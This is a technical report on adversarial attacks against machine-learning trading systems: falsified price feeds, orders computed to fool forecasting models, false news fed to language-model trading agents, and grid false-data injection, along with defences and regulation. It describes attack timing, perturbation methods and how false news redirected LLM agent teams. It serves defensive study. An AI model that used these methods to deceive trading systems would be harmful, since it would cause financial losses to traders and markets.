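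A few large cases also dominate the totals. Mango accounts for more than a quarter of the 2022 estimate. Eisenberg later returned about $67 million under an agreement with the holders of Mango's tokens, so the final loss was much smaller than the amount taken. Counts can miss small, unreported attacks and rarely include failed attempts, so they can't show how often an attack succeeds.

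## How these attacks differ from attacks on image classifiers and other systems

Much of what researchers know about adversarial examples comes from work on image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. The attacker usually has the finished picture, can change any pixel, and knows the correct label. An attacker in a live market has few of these advantages. The table compares an attack on a stored picture with three ways of misleading a trading program.

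| | Stored picture | Altered price feed | Deceptive orders | False news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the attacker see the whole input first? | Yes | No, later prices haven't arrived | No, other traders' later orders haven't arrived | Only the attacker's own text |
| Does a correct answer exist at the time? | Yes | No, it depends on a later price | No, it depends on a later price | The report is already false, but nobody knows where the price will go |
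| What limits the change? | Usually a mathematical measure of size | Size, whole cents, and consistency between fields such as the high and the close | Money, whole shares, and the risk that somebody fills the order | It has to look like news |
| Does the change persist and provoke reactions? | No | It stays in the victim's price history, but outsiders react only to the victim's trades | It stays until somebody fills it or the attacker cancels it, and anyone can react | It stays online, and readers can act on it or expose it |
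| Who else sees it? | Often nobody | Everyone who gets data from the altered source | Everyone with a detailed enough feed | Everyone who follows the source |
| What counts as unnoticed? | A person sees no difference | It passes filters and looks like a routine error | It looks like ordinary trading to the exchange and regulators | It looks like ordinary news |
| What does success earn? | Whatever the wrong label allows, such as entry to a building | Usually nothing unless the attacker also trades | Usually nothing unless the attacker also trades | Usually nothing unless the attacker also trades |

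### Attacking an input that is still arriving

As Gong and colleagues pointed out, an attacker on a live stream can see only past data and change only future data. The attacker also has to choose when to attack. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (2021), which gives financial markets as an example of streaming data, studies an attacker who must make k successful attacks among n data points. The attacker must decide whether to attack each point as it arrives and can't return to earlier ones.

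Mathematicians call this the secretary problem, after an employer who interviews candidates one at a time and must accept or reject each before seeing the next. With one position to fill, the best rule is to reject the first 37 percent and then take the first candidate who is better than all of them. This finds the best candidate about 37 percent of the time. An American trading day has 390 minutes, so an attacker who wanted to alter a single one-minute price record would watch the first 143 minutes, noting how easy each forecast would have been to change, and then attack the first record that looked easier than any before it.

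In the experiments, a simple one-step attack combined with a rule for choosing when to attack seemed to transfer better than a stronger attack that refines its perturbation over many rounds. Timing can therefore matter more than finding the best perturbation. This probably applies to price feeds too, where making fewer changes also lowers the chance of discovery. But the attacker must examine each record before deciding whether to alter it, so the method suits someone who controls the connection and can briefly hold records back. Someone who only places orders can't do this to other people's orders.

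Many streaming models also keep their recent inputs, so one altered record affects several decisions. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (2023) tests an attacker who can change only the newest input, because the model has already processed the older ones. At each step, the attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error and leaves the input alone if it can't find one. The researchers found that models with shorter windows were more robust. The trading program attacked by Nehemya and colleagues used 25 records for each forecast, so by this reasoning it would be more exposed than one that used five. However, the researchers tested their attack on speech and movement data with windows of only two inputs, so their result is weak evidence about a window of 25.

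Attacks on game-playing agents give more evidence about timing. In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) attacked an agent trained to play Pong, a video tennis game, by slightly altering the screen images it received. Altering only every tenth image had little effect. But when they computed a new perturbation every tenth image and reused it on the images in between, the attack worked as well as computing a new perturbation for every image.

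This supports the idea of preparing a change in advance, which is how universal perturbations of a price feed work. The comparison is limited, though, because each Pong image is entirely new, so the attacker can apply the same pattern to all of it each time. A price-forecasting program already holds most of the records in its window, and the attacker usually can't change those a second time. *ROOM* also points out that a universal perturbation doesn't use live observations, so it can't adapt when conditions change.

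Kos and Song then altered images only when the agent's estimate of its future reward was high, which tended to be just before it scored. This took about 120 altered images per game and did far more damage than altering every tenth image, which took about 125. Someone attacking a trading program could similarly wait until it was about to place a large order, but would need to know the program's internal estimates or guess them from its behavior.

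Behzadan and Munir describe a more ambitious attack by Lin and colleagues, who tried to steer game-playing agents into a chosen situation within 40 steps. The attack succeeded about 70 percent of the time in three of the five games. Lin and colleagues blamed their failure in the other two on several enemies whose random moves their model couldn't predict. A busy market has many traders whose next moves are hard to predict, so it is probably more like the two games where the attack failed.

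### Forecasts that come true because the program believed them

An image classifier that labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign is wrong immediately, and its mistake doesn't change the sign. A price forecast can't be judged right or wrong until the later price is known, and by then the trading system may have traded on the forecast and moved the price.

Suppose an attack makes a program forecast a rise in the price of the share in the first section's invented order book. The best bid is $10.00 and the best offer is $10.02, so the midpoint is $10.01. The program buys 600 shares, taking all 200 offered at $10.02 and all 400 offered at $10.03. The best offer is now $10.04 and the midpoint has risen to $10.02, so if nothing else happens, the program's own purchase has made the forecast correct.

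The program has still lost money, because it paid $6,016 for shares that it could immediately sell to the waiting buyers for only $5,997. Someone who only counts correct forecasts would see a success and miss the $19 loss. The price may also fall back once the program stops buying, so whether the forecast counts as right can depend on how soon someone checks it.

The effect grows when the same manipulation deceives many programs. Wang and Saxena argue that a population of deceived news-reading agents could create the same pressure on a price as several known forms of manipulation, "with no spoofing required". The agents' purchases would also raise the trading volume through genuine trades, unlike wash trading, in which a manipulator creates fake volume by trading with themselves. A program that checks for high volume to confirm a price rise would find it. Wang and Saxena's test on past prices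 assumed that the agents' trades had no effect on the price, so it didn't include this feedback.

Researchers who study market makers have begun to include the effect of trades on price. Earlier work trained a market maker against an adversary in a simulation where completed trades didn't directly move the price. *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026) adds this effect and notes that it changes the value of the shares the market maker already holds. A deceived program's purchases might push up the paper value of its existing shares, which would make the mistake look profitable until the program tried to sell.

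An attacker's orders can also make a forecast come true without any trade by the victim. In the invented order book, an extra order for 1,200 shares at $9.98 lowers the size-weighted average by 0.8 cents. Suppose a model trained to predict this average treats the drop as temporary and forecasts a rise. If the attacker then cancels the order, the average rises and the forecast is correct. Goldblum and colleagues scored forecasts against a recorded market in which the attacker's orders had no later effect, so some forecasts they counted as errors might have been correct in a live market.

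All this makes a fooling rate harder to interpret for trading programs than for image classifiers. The damage from an attack on a trading program is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the attack, and only a simulation can show both.

### Limits on the change, and who would notice it

Researchers who attack image classifiers usually limit the size of their changes to an image, as measured by a norm, and use projection to replace any change that is too large with the nearest permitted one.

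Goldblum and colleagues limited the attacker's money instead. They say that an attack that goes over budget has no unique nearest set of affordable orders to move back to, so they made the size of each search step random and stopped when the money ran out. This seems to result more from trading in whole shares, which can leave two affordable sets equally near, than from the budget itself. If fractional shares were allowed, there would always be exactly one nearest set. The whole-share rule also protected Nvidia in their experiment, so a detail with no equivalent in images can decide whether an attack works.

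Research on malware is a better guide to such limits than research on images. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, explains that attacks designed for continuous data such as pixels often produce impossible inputs in cybersecurity. An attacker may find feature values that would fool a malware detector but be unable to write a working program that has them. Attackers who change a trading program's computed features have the same problem. For example, the attack by Faghan and colleagues gave an agent an impossible relative strength index.

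Research on image classifiers often treats a small change as one that a person wouldn't notice. Goldblum and colleagues likewise say that a human couldn't tell one of their altered order books from the original. This matters less in trading, because nobody looks at 100 snapshots a second. The people most likely to notice an attack would be reviewing other records, such as one account's orders over several weeks. An attacker who repeats a fixed schedule of orders creates a pattern in those records, even if each order is tiny. An attacker who alters a data feed, by contrast, might get away with a fairly large change if it resembled a common fault.

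### An order placed to deceive is true market data

Most thinking about adversarial examples starts from a clean input x, to which an attacker adds a change v. Removing v restores x. An altered price feed fits this description because the exchange has the true price and the victim could get a correct copy.

A deceptive order is a real offer until the trader cancels it. Suppose the spoofer in the hypothetical order book offers to buy 2,000 shares at $9.99, intending to cancel. The exchange will enforce that offer while it stands, so someone who wants to sell 2,000 shares can sell 300 at $10.00 and 1,700 at $9.99. Without the spoofer's order, the visible buyers want only 1,600 shares in total. A program that deleted the order from its copy of the book would therefore misjudge what it could sell.

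The order is deceptive because of the trader's intention, which isn't in the data. An honest trader could place an identical order, and a program that ignored it would miss real demand. The program has to decide before it can see whether the trader cancels, and even a cancellation wouldn't prove deception, since honest traders cancel orders constantly.

Knowing which orders were deceptive isn't enough to reconstruct the order book that would have existed without them. Other traders may already have bought shares, raised their bids or withdrawn their offers in response, and the effects of those reactions remain after the deceptive orders are gone. Simulations appear to have a clean book only because they start from a recording, which may contain someone else's spoofing.

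Vassilev and colleagues describe an experiment in which Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on road signs so that a classifier misread them. The camera recorded the stickers accurately, just as an exchange accurately reports a spoofer's order. A stop sign with stickers on it still means stop, and a human can see that. A spoofer's order to buy 2,000 shares, however, does let someone sell 2,000 shares, whatever the spoofer intended.

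Another difference, which Goldblum and colleagues point out, is that a trader controls the victim's input more directly than someone who alters a stop sign. A trader's order enters the public feed as an exact price and quantity. The sign's attacker can't control how the picture will turn out, because distance, angle, light and the camera all affect it, so they compute a pattern that works on average over many simulated views.

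This is true of the attacker's own orders, but the rest of the book keeps changing while they are in it. An attacker who needs an order to be at the third price level can't stop the best price from moving, and a victim that gets snapshots from a broker may miss the order entirely. The attacker therefore has to prepare for different markets, much as someone who puts a sticker on a road sign has to prepare for different light. Unlike the sticker, an order also exposes the attacker to a trade, because another trader could fill it by selling the attacker 2,000 shares.

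### Opponents in the same environment

Behzadan and Munir list five parts of a reinforcement learning agent that someone could attack: its environment, its sensors, its reward, its memory and its means of acting. For a self-driving car, moving obstacles around on the road changes the environment, while shining a laser into the camera attacks a sensor. For a trading agent, placing an order changes the environment, while falsifying the feed attacks a sensor. A second data source helps against a falsified feed but not against a placed order, because both sources will show the order, just as two cameras with a clear view will both see a real obstacle.

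They also separate security from adversarial reinforcement learning, in which agents compete for reward, because an attacker may not be a learning agent and competing isn't necessarily attacking. This distinction is hard to make in markets, where traders routinely profit from each other's mistakes. Ataiefard and Hemmati trained a trading adversary that only bought and sold in the same simulated market as its victim. It would be hard to tell from a few of its orders whether it was attacking or just trading badly.

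*Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* treats unfavourable market conditions as the moves of an adversary in a zero-sum game, where the adversary gains whatever the market maker loses. Training against the worst case instead of an average one is useful, but this adversary is a mathematical device that pays nothing for its moves. A real attacker pays fees and can lose money along with the victim, as Ataiefard and Hemmati's adversary did, so a market maker's losses in such a game are weak evidence that anyone could afford to cause them.

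### False readings in power grids

A power grid's control centre can't measure everything, so it uses a method called state estimation to work out what is happening from many meters. In the simplest version, the readings z depend on the state x of the grid through

z = Hx + errors

where H is a table of numbers that describes how the grid fits together. The control centre finds the state that best explains the readings, then checks the residual, the part that this state can't explain. A large residual suggests a faulty meter.

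An attacker who knows H can add Hc to the readings, where c is any false change in the state. The control centre's estimate moves by c, and the residual stays exactly the same because

(z + Hc) − H(x + c) = z − Hx

For example, suppose one meter shows 100 units of power entering a junction and two others show 60 and 40 leaving it. If an attacker changes the 100 to 110, the readings no longer add up unless the attacker also changes the 60 to 70.

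This research goes back to a 2009 conference paper, *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids*. Later work cites it, including *Data Framing Attack on State Estimation* (2013). *Vulnerabilities of Smart Grid State Estimation against False Data Injection Attack* (2014) notes that checks for bad data generally rely on residuals, so the weakness is widespread.

In trading too, a consistency check stops only an attacker who can't change all the related values. Someone who controls the whole feed from a broker can make the high, low and closing prices agree, just as the grid attacker makes the meters agree. The control centre may have no independent readings to compare with the meters, but other companies publish the price of the same share at the same moment, and a hacker inside one broker can't change what they publish.

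Comparing readings can also help an attacker. *Data Attacks on Power Grids* (Deka, Baldick and Vishwanath, 2015) describes an attack that deliberately fails the check, using false readings chosen so that the control centre blames correct meters and discards their readings. In simulations, this attack needed roughly half as many false readings as one that had to stay hidden, and it also worked on grids that hidden attacks couldn't harm. A trading program that discards whichever price disagrees with the rest may have a similar weakness if one attacker can reach several of its sources. For instance, if two of its three vendors resell the same corrupted feed, the program might discard the correct price from the third.

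The grid attacker may also find it easier to make money. Some electricity markets calculate prices from the estimated state of the grid and let traders bet on those prices without delivering any power. According to *Smart False Data Injection attacks against State Estimation in Power Grid* (2018), an attacker could place such bets while injecting false readings. The false readings change the calculated price, so the attacker doesn't need to trick a trading program into buying enough to move it. This is closer to manipulating a blockchain's price oracle than to deceiving a model that forecasts share prices.

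### When today's attack becomes tomorrow's training data

Training-data poisoning changes the examples a model learns from, whereas the attacks compared so far change the inputs to a trained model. Vassilev and colleagues trace poisoning to attacks on software that learned to recognise computer worms (2006) and spam (2008).

In a market, an attack on a model's live inputs can also corrupt its training data. Trading firms retrain their models on recent data, so deceptive orders that a model reads today may be among its training examples next month. The attacker doesn't have to break into the firm to put them there. False prices on a broker's feed could also enter the training data if the firm stores them without checking them against a clean history.

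When a price model is retrained on data that includes false orders, the effect depends on the labels paired with those orders. In ordinary data poisoning, the attacker may attach a wrong label to an example, such as marking spam as harmless. In a price model, the market supplies the label, which is the price movement that came next. If no particular price movement follows a series of false orders, retraining would teach the model to ignore the pattern, and the attack would slowly stop working. If the deceived programs' own purchases raise the price, retraining would teach the model that the pattern comes before a rise, which is what the attacker wants.

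Poisoned market data may also be hard to detect. Behzadan and Munir explain that people usually detect poisoning by looking for a shift in the training examples, which works badly for a reinforcement learning agent because its own exploration constantly changes those examples. Market data also shifts for many reasons unrelated to attacks. None of the trading experiments described in this report tested an attack that lasted through retraining, so nobody knows which of these effects would be stronger.

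### Where the attacks fit in the NIST classification

The March 2025 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, was still the latest in mid-November 2026. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by whether they happen during or after training. It covers adversarial machine learning, which it defines as attacks that "exploit the statistical, data-based nature of ML systems". It leaves out ordinary hacking, which other classifications cover.

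| Attack on a trading system | Closest NIST category | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Computed changes to a price feed | Evasion, through control of the data a finished model receives | Well, except that the break-in falls outside |
| Orders computed to fool a model | Evasion, through the same kind of control | Partly, because the orders cost money and other traders react |
| False news for a language-model agent | Control of resources that a model reads while running | Partly, because NIST links this to prompt injection |
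| Deceptive data that ends up in training | Data poisoning | Well |
| A broker that copies a client's model | Model extraction | Well |
| Delayed or missing price messages | None specific to machine learning | Poorly, since a simple program would suffer too |
| Quote stuffing | Energy-latency attacks, which slow a model down | Poorly, since the orders overload ordinary software |
| Manipulated price oracles | None | Not at all if no model is involved |

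NIST's glossary describes prompt injection as exploiting the way a system joins untrusted text to trusted instructions. A false news story also reaches the agent that way, so it could count as prompt injection under NIST's definition. Wang and Saxena's narrower definition, which requires an instruction, is more useful for judging filters.

The classification's categories of knowledge fit trading well. It classes an attacker who knows the victim's features but not its model as grey-box, and lists finance as a field where this assumption matters. The transfer test by Nehemya and colleagues makes the same assumption. In the usual black-box setting, the attacker can query the victim's model and see its answers, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An outsider cannot query a private trading program this way.

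The main gap in the NIST classification is cost. It has no category for the money an attacker risks, the chance that another trader accepts a false order, or the trades needed to profit from a wrong forecast. These factors determine whether most attacks in this report are worth attempting, so a firm that used only the NIST categories could identify an attack correctly and still misjudge how likely it is.

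### Old crimes under a new name?

A sceptic could argue, with good reason, that these attacks are ordinary market manipulation and computer intrusion with some mathematics added. Changing a price feed requires a dishonest broker or a break-in, and either would be a serious problem even without machine learning. Goldblum and colleagues describe spoofers' orders as "naive hand-crafted adversarial perturbations". On that description, spoofers were attacking models before such attacks had a name, and regulators already had rules against spoofing.

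Attacks in other fields also suggest that criminals rarely need mathematics to fool a classifier. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The criminals had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none seemed to have computed a perturbation. In late 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or other people's pictures.

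The phishing study examined only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would have missed any attack that made the detector misclassify a page with high confidence. It shows that simple methods are common but doesn't rule out that some attackers use better ones.

The best reply to the sceptic is that a break-in could let someone change a price but wouldn't show them which 4-cent change will alter a forecast. In the order-book experiment, computed orders did far more damage than random orders worth many times as much. Goldblum and colleagues suggest that computed orders may also be harder to detect than a human spoofer's, but they didn't test this against any real surveillance system.

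Computed orders can also deceive in a different way from traditional spoofing, which creates a false impression of supply or demand that a person would understand. A computed order may exploit a quirk in one formula, and can even push a forecast in the opposite direction to what a person would expect. Someone checking for orders that misrepresent demand might see nothing wrong with it.

Attackers' access, motives and ways of making money are mostly the same as in older crimes. The new element is a method for choosing small changes to the data that affect a model much more than their size suggests. Researchers have demonstrated this method on recorded data and in simulations, but no public case shows a criminal using it against a trading program, and the thefts described earlier in this report succeeded without it.

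## Which defences work against which attacker

Traders who distrust a broker and traders who worry about spoofers need different defences. The table compares six defences against the three main ways of misleading a trading program.

| Defence | Falsified feed | Deceptive orders | False news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing independent feeds | Exposes the false copy | No help, because every feed carries the order | No help, unless the trader also compares news sources |
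| Anomaly filters | Catch large errors, miss small ones | Catch some familiar patterns | Catch hidden instructions, miss plain false reports |
| Robust training | Weakens known perturbations but costs accuracy | Probably similar | Little evidence |
| Source checks | No help | No help | Stop unsupported reports but delay the response to true ones |
| Order and position limits | Reduce the loss | Reduce the loss | Reduce the loss |
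| Surveillance | Can find the attack afterwards | Can identify the account behind the orders | Can find someone who traded just before the story |

### Comparing independent feeds

Nehemya and colleagues suggest that a trader could collect the same market data from several brokers, compare it and discard anything that doesn't match. They didn't test this, but it should expose a hacker on one connection or inside a broker's systems. It should even expose a dishonest broker, which authentication can't do. To catch malware on the trader's computer, the comparison would have to run on a different machine.

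Comparing feeds can't expose a deceptive order, because every sufficiently detailed feed will show it. The feeds will also agree if an insider at the exchange changes the data before it goes out.

The hard part is deciding how large a mismatch to tolerate. Feeds often disagree even when nobody has tampered with them, as the 120 million mismatches of 2016 showed, and Nehemya and colleagues warn that technical faults and time differences between brokers would trigger false alarms. But a trader who ignores every difference below 5 cents would miss the researchers' average change of 3.6 cents to a $141 share.

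Comparing two brokers' records could expose a universal perturbation, because the attacker reuses the same pattern. Suppose the brokers' one-minute records typically differ by about 5 cents at random. If a trader lines up 100 of the program's input windows and averages the differences at each position, the random part shrinks to about 0.5 cents (5 divided by the square root of 100). A change of 3.6 cents at the same position in every window would then be obvious. Nobody seems to have tried this on a trading feed, and an attacker could respond by alternating between several patterns.

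Cost is another obstacle, since an individual trader would have to pay several brokers for data. Comparing the day's stored prices with another source after the market closes is cheaper. That won't prevent the first bad trades, but it could stop an attack from continuing for weeks.

### Anomaly filters and rare attacks

An anomaly filter looks for suspicious data without needing a second copy for comparison. A simple one might reject any price more than 10 percent away from the previous price. That would have removed most of the absurd test prices of July 2017 but would let through a change of 0.025 percent.

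To test whether a smarter filter could find such small changes, Nehemya and colleagues trained two detectors: a neural network and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a window of prices according to the most similar windows in its training data. The defender had a large and admittedly unrealistic advantage because it knew the exact perturbation, the data used to compute it, and the share of windows that contained it. The attacker couldn't change the perturbation to avoid the detectors.

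The nearest-neighbour classifier missed the altered data. The neural network found more of it but raised too many false alarms to be reliable. Both detectors got worse over the six test weeks, so a trader would have to retrain them every few weeks. The researchers suggest that a detector has to know what normal market behaviour looks like, which is nearly as hard as predicting the market. A complex detector would also slow down the trading program.

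Part of the problem may have been that the training set had too few altered examples. The researchers trained the detectors on the data they had used to compute the perturbation, after altering a tenth of it. If that data was the 120 windows described earlier, each detector had only about 12 altered examples. But a real defender wouldn't have the attacker's perturbation to train with.

Even a much better detector would struggle if attacks are rare. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is

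precision = r × p ÷ (r × p + a × (1 − p))

where p is the share of inputs that someone has corrupted, r is the recall (the share of corrupted inputs that the detector finds), and a is the false-alarm rate (the share of clean inputs that it flags). Suppose the detector has a recall of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

| Corrupted inputs | Correct alarms per million inputs | False alarms per million inputs | Precision |
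|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The detector is equally good in every row, and only the number of attacks changes. Nehemya and colleagues altered 10 percent of their test data, which puts their experiment in the top row, where precision is easiest to achieve.

A firm that reads one-minute records for 500 American shares receives 195,000 records a day. If one in 10,000 were corrupted, this detector would raise about 1,950 false alarms and 19 correct ones. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,000 for half of its alarms to be correct.

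The calculation treats each record separately. An attacker who alters one share's feed for an hour would set off many alarms in a row, so a firm could wait for several alarms on the same share before acting. This would remove many isolated false alarms, but it would help less with a faulty feed or a sudden price movement, which can also set off many alarms together.

### Training the model to resist

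A firm can try to make its model less sensitive to bad data instead of filtering that data out. In adversarial retraining, the firm adds perturbations to some of the training examples but keeps the correct labels, so that the model learns to ignore the perturbations. This doesn't slow the program down after training.

Nehemya and colleagues retrained a model with different proportions of altered examples. When these made up 40 percent of the retraining data, the targeted fooling rate fell from over 90 percent to about 70 percent. But the model's accuracy on clean data also fell, from nearly 70 percent to a little under 60 percent.

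The fooling rate is about 50 percent even without an attack, so retraining removed about half of the attack's effect. It also reduced the model's advantage over guessing by about half.

If retraining a model to resist attacks makes it less accurate on clean data, it is a poor choice unless attacks are very common. Suppose the original model is right 70 percent of the time on clean data and 50 percent under attack, while the retrained model is right 60 percent of the time on both. The retrained model is more accurate overall only if more than half of all inputs are under attack. A firm might still prefer it if trades made under attack cost much more than ordinary mistakes.

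Nehemya and colleagues conclude that this kind of training is unsuitable for trading, and say the retrained model might be guessing at random. Both claims go a bit too far, because accuracy just under 60 percent on balanced data is better than guessing, and they tested only one method. Their test may also overstate the protection, because the attacker reused the old perturbation, while a real attacker could compute a new one against the retrained model. The researchers cite work by Carlini and Wagner that got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

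The more recent experiment in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* had better results, but its adversary chose market conditions, not false inputs. For each simulation run, the adversary could set the price trend, how many orders arrived, how much they clustered, and how far each trade moved the price. In 18 of 19 test markets, the average of the worst 10 percent of outcomes was higher for the market maker trained against this adversary than for one trained on random conditions. In one harsh market, that average was a gain of 10.7 instead of a loss of 1.4.

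It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from training against the adversary. The new market maker also had a recurrent network to help it follow the order of recent events, which the randomly trained one lacked. An earlier adversarial method had no such network, and its adversary controlled fewer conditions. It beat random training in only 9 of the 19 markets. The researchers didn't report a test that combined the recurrent network with random training, so the network may account for most of the improvement.

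This training protects against model error, which occurs when the market behaves differently from what the designers assumed. The data in the simulation is always accurate, but an attacker can falsify the data while the market behaves normally, or add orders designed to mislead one particular model.

The simulated market maker uses only the time and the number of shares it holds to set how far from the midpoint price it places its orders. Since it doesn't read the order book, a spoofer would have trouble influencing that distance directly. But the order prices still depend on the midpoint, so if an attacker raised the reported midpoint by 5 cents, both orders would be 5 cents too high, however well the market maker had been trained for bad markets.

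### Checking the news

As Wang and Saxena explain, a filter that examines only the wording of a news story can't distinguish a false report that a chief executive has been arrested from a true one with the same wording. It must block both or let both through. Removing signs of credibility, such as a named source, doesn't help, because true reports have them too.

Wang and Saxena tested whether three teams of language-model agents would do better than a single agent. In the chain, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to the trader. In the star, three analysts covering company finances, price patterns and market mood report to an aggregator, which writes a summary for the trader. In the debate, three analysts exchange views over two rounds before the trader decides. The researchers ran 200 attacks on each team, using eight stocks and one example of each of their five types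 of false information.

| Arrangement | Attacks that changed the action, compared with a single agent's normal decision | Compared with the team's own normal decision |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 75% |
| Chain | 28% | 31% |
| Star | 9% | 10% |
| Debate | 74% | 84% |

The last column is the fairer measure, because a team that rarely trades could otherwise appear to resist attacks. By either measure, the star did far better than the debate. Wang and Saxena think that discussing the false story made three analysts seem to agree, and that the trader acted because of this. In the star, the trader received a more cautious summary.

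None of these teams checked where the story came from. All the analysts read the same feed, so their agreement was not evidence that a second source had confirmed it. The false story appeared in at least one agent's output in every run, even when the attack failed. The star seems to work by making the trader less willing to act, and could make the trader equally unwilling to act on a real emergency.

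On ordinary news, the single agent and the star each traded only one of the eight stocks. Wang and Saxena put the star's false-alarm rate at about zero, but the test didn't include true reports as dramatic as the false ones, so it can't rule out that the star would reject dramatic true reports as well. They recommend judging every defence by how many attacks succeed at a fixed rate of false alarms on realistic news, a test the star hasn't yet passed.

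Checking sources directly would be better in principle. An agent could act only on announcements signed by the company or filed with the SEC, but it would then miss true stories that journalists break first. A signature also shows only where a message came from, not whether it is true. The false White House report of 2013 came from the Associated Press's real account, so checking the account would not have exposed it.

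The agent could instead wait for a second outlet to confirm the news through its own reporting. An attacker with several accounts can easily fake agreement within one feed. The delay matters to a fast trader but less to an agent like TradingAgents, which already takes about four minutes to decide. In an earlier review of 15 academic trading systems, Wang and Saxena found none that both verified the origin of a news item and compared it with other outlets.

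### Limits on orders and positions

A limit on trade size reduces the loss from a mistaken trade but doesn't prevent the trade. It works the same way whether the program acted on a false price, a deceptive order or a fake story.

Wang and Saxena propose limiting how much any single unconfirmed item can change a position. Their agent could spend $20,000, so a limit of 10 percent of that amount would reduce its typical trade on a false story from $16,000 to $2,000. An attacker could still cause $16,000 of trades by posting eight false stories, so the firm would also need to limit the total change from unconfirmed items.

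Cautious instructions offer some protection too. Across five stocks, changing the agent from an aggressive to a conservative setting cut the attack's success rate from 70 to 28 percent. But on Amazon and Tesla, which the agent was already planning to buy, the attack succeeded 70 percent of the time, the same rate as on the medium setting. It never succeeded on the other three, where the agent planned to do nothing.

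#### American rules

Large parts of the industry must already use order limits. The US market access rule covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or let customers do so. According to SEC staff guidance, these brokers must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and reject orders outside reasonable limits on price or size. The final rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010), generally requires the broker to keep direct and exclusive control of these safeguards. It also requires that the broker's surveillance staff receive an immediate report of each completed trade.

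In the rule's best-known case, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital flooded the market with unintended orders in 2012. The firm agreed the next year to pay $12 million to settle SEC charges that it had broken the rule, according to Mondaq.

FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guidance page for brokers, criticises firms that don't document a review of their controls at least once a year. It recommends testing whether the limits would stop mistaken orders in different situations, such as a large order for a thinly traded share. It also advises having backup reference data, so that a control can use the last sale price or the previous day's closing price if the national best price is missing.

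This advice covers missing data but not falsified data. If a price limit uses the same feed as the trading program, an attacker who raises the feed's prices also raises the limit, so the limit should use a separate source. An order of normal size at the current market price would still pass, even if an attack had distorted the forecast behind it.

Another set of American rules, Regulation SCI, requires exchanges, the processors of the consolidated feed and the operators of some other important market systems to keep their technology secure and resilient. It doesn't apply to ordinary trading firms.

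#### European rules

The European Union has more detailed requirements. Under its MiFID II law and related technical standards, firms that trade by algorithm must limit the price, value and volume of their orders and the number of messages they send. They must be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once in an emergency. They must also review their systems every year and test them with twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. This test shows whether a system can cope with a flood of data, but not whether it can cope with data that is subtly wrong.

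The same standards require annual tests that simulate cyberattacks. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to protect the authenticity and integrity of their data, including data in transit. These rules address hostile tampering with a feed, but complying with DORA wouldn't stop a deceptive order, because the order arrives as authentic data from the correct exchange.

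American and European trading rules don't seem to require firms to test how a prediction model responds to inputs chosen to mislead it. The EU's AI Act requires protection against adversarial examples for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes credit scoring but not share trading.

### Surveillance by exchanges and regulators

Unlike traders, regulators can find out who placed an order, collect data from many brokers, and spend days analysing a single minute of trading. Nehemya and colleagues suggest using these methods when the market behaves strangely, even if they are too expensive for everyday use.

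Surveillance is particularly useful against deceptive orders. It mainly involves finding suspicious patterns among millions of ordinary orders, and human experts have traditionally done much of this work. In *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning*, Lin and Yang (2025) trained neural networks to help find these patterns.

One study tested spoofing detectors by inserting artificial spoofing into one day of Nasdaq data for Cisco, Tesla and Intel from January 2015. The original data had no reported manipulation. Each case had one genuine order and 10 to 15 false ones, spread over the five best price levels on the opposite side of the order book. The spoofer cancelled the false orders together, 100 to 500 milliseconds after the genuine order traded. The best detector found 95 percent of the manipulated orders, and 40 percent of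 its alarms were correct.

About 5 percent of the orders in the test were manipulated. These figures imply that the detector flagged about 7.5 percent of the ordinary orders, far more than the 1 percent in the earlier example. Manipulated orders made up only 0.03 percent of the orders in the main training data. If they were that rare in the test, only about one alarm in 250 would be correct. A less sensitive setting would raise fewer false alarms but miss more spoofing, and Lin and Yang deliberately gave more weight to finding manipulation than to avoiding false alarms.

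They conclude that spoofing across several price levels is harder to detect than spoofing at the best price, which matters because orders computed to fool a model tend to be far from the best price. Their preferred score was much lower for false orders below the best price (0.45) than for those at all levels (0.68), but this score falls when the target is rarer. In both cases, the detector ranked a manipulated order as more suspicious than an ordinary one about 97 percent of the time. Much of the apparent difficulty may therefore come from having fewer false orders to find below the best price.

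A bigger problem is that the artificial spoofers in the training and test data followed the same pattern. The experiment doesn't show whether the detector would recognise a different pattern, such as the simulated attack by Goldblum and colleagues, in which the attacker never cancels an order.

The detector also judges each moment partly by what happens next, so it suits an investigator better than a live trading program.

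Investigators can also look for accounts that profited by buying or selling just before the victims did, since someone who posts a false story or alters a broker's feed usually has to trade as well. Investigators don't need to understand the victim's model to do this. The search wouldn't find a saboteur who never trades, and if the attacker placed deceptive orders, American prosecutors would still have to prove intent.

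### The cost of a false halt

It quickly becomes expensive to stop trading after every alarm from a filter if false alarms are common. A program that receives one record a minute, has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and stops for ten minutes after each alarm would spend about a tenth of the day not trading. Stopping also does not remove all risk, because the program can still lose money on shares it already holds.

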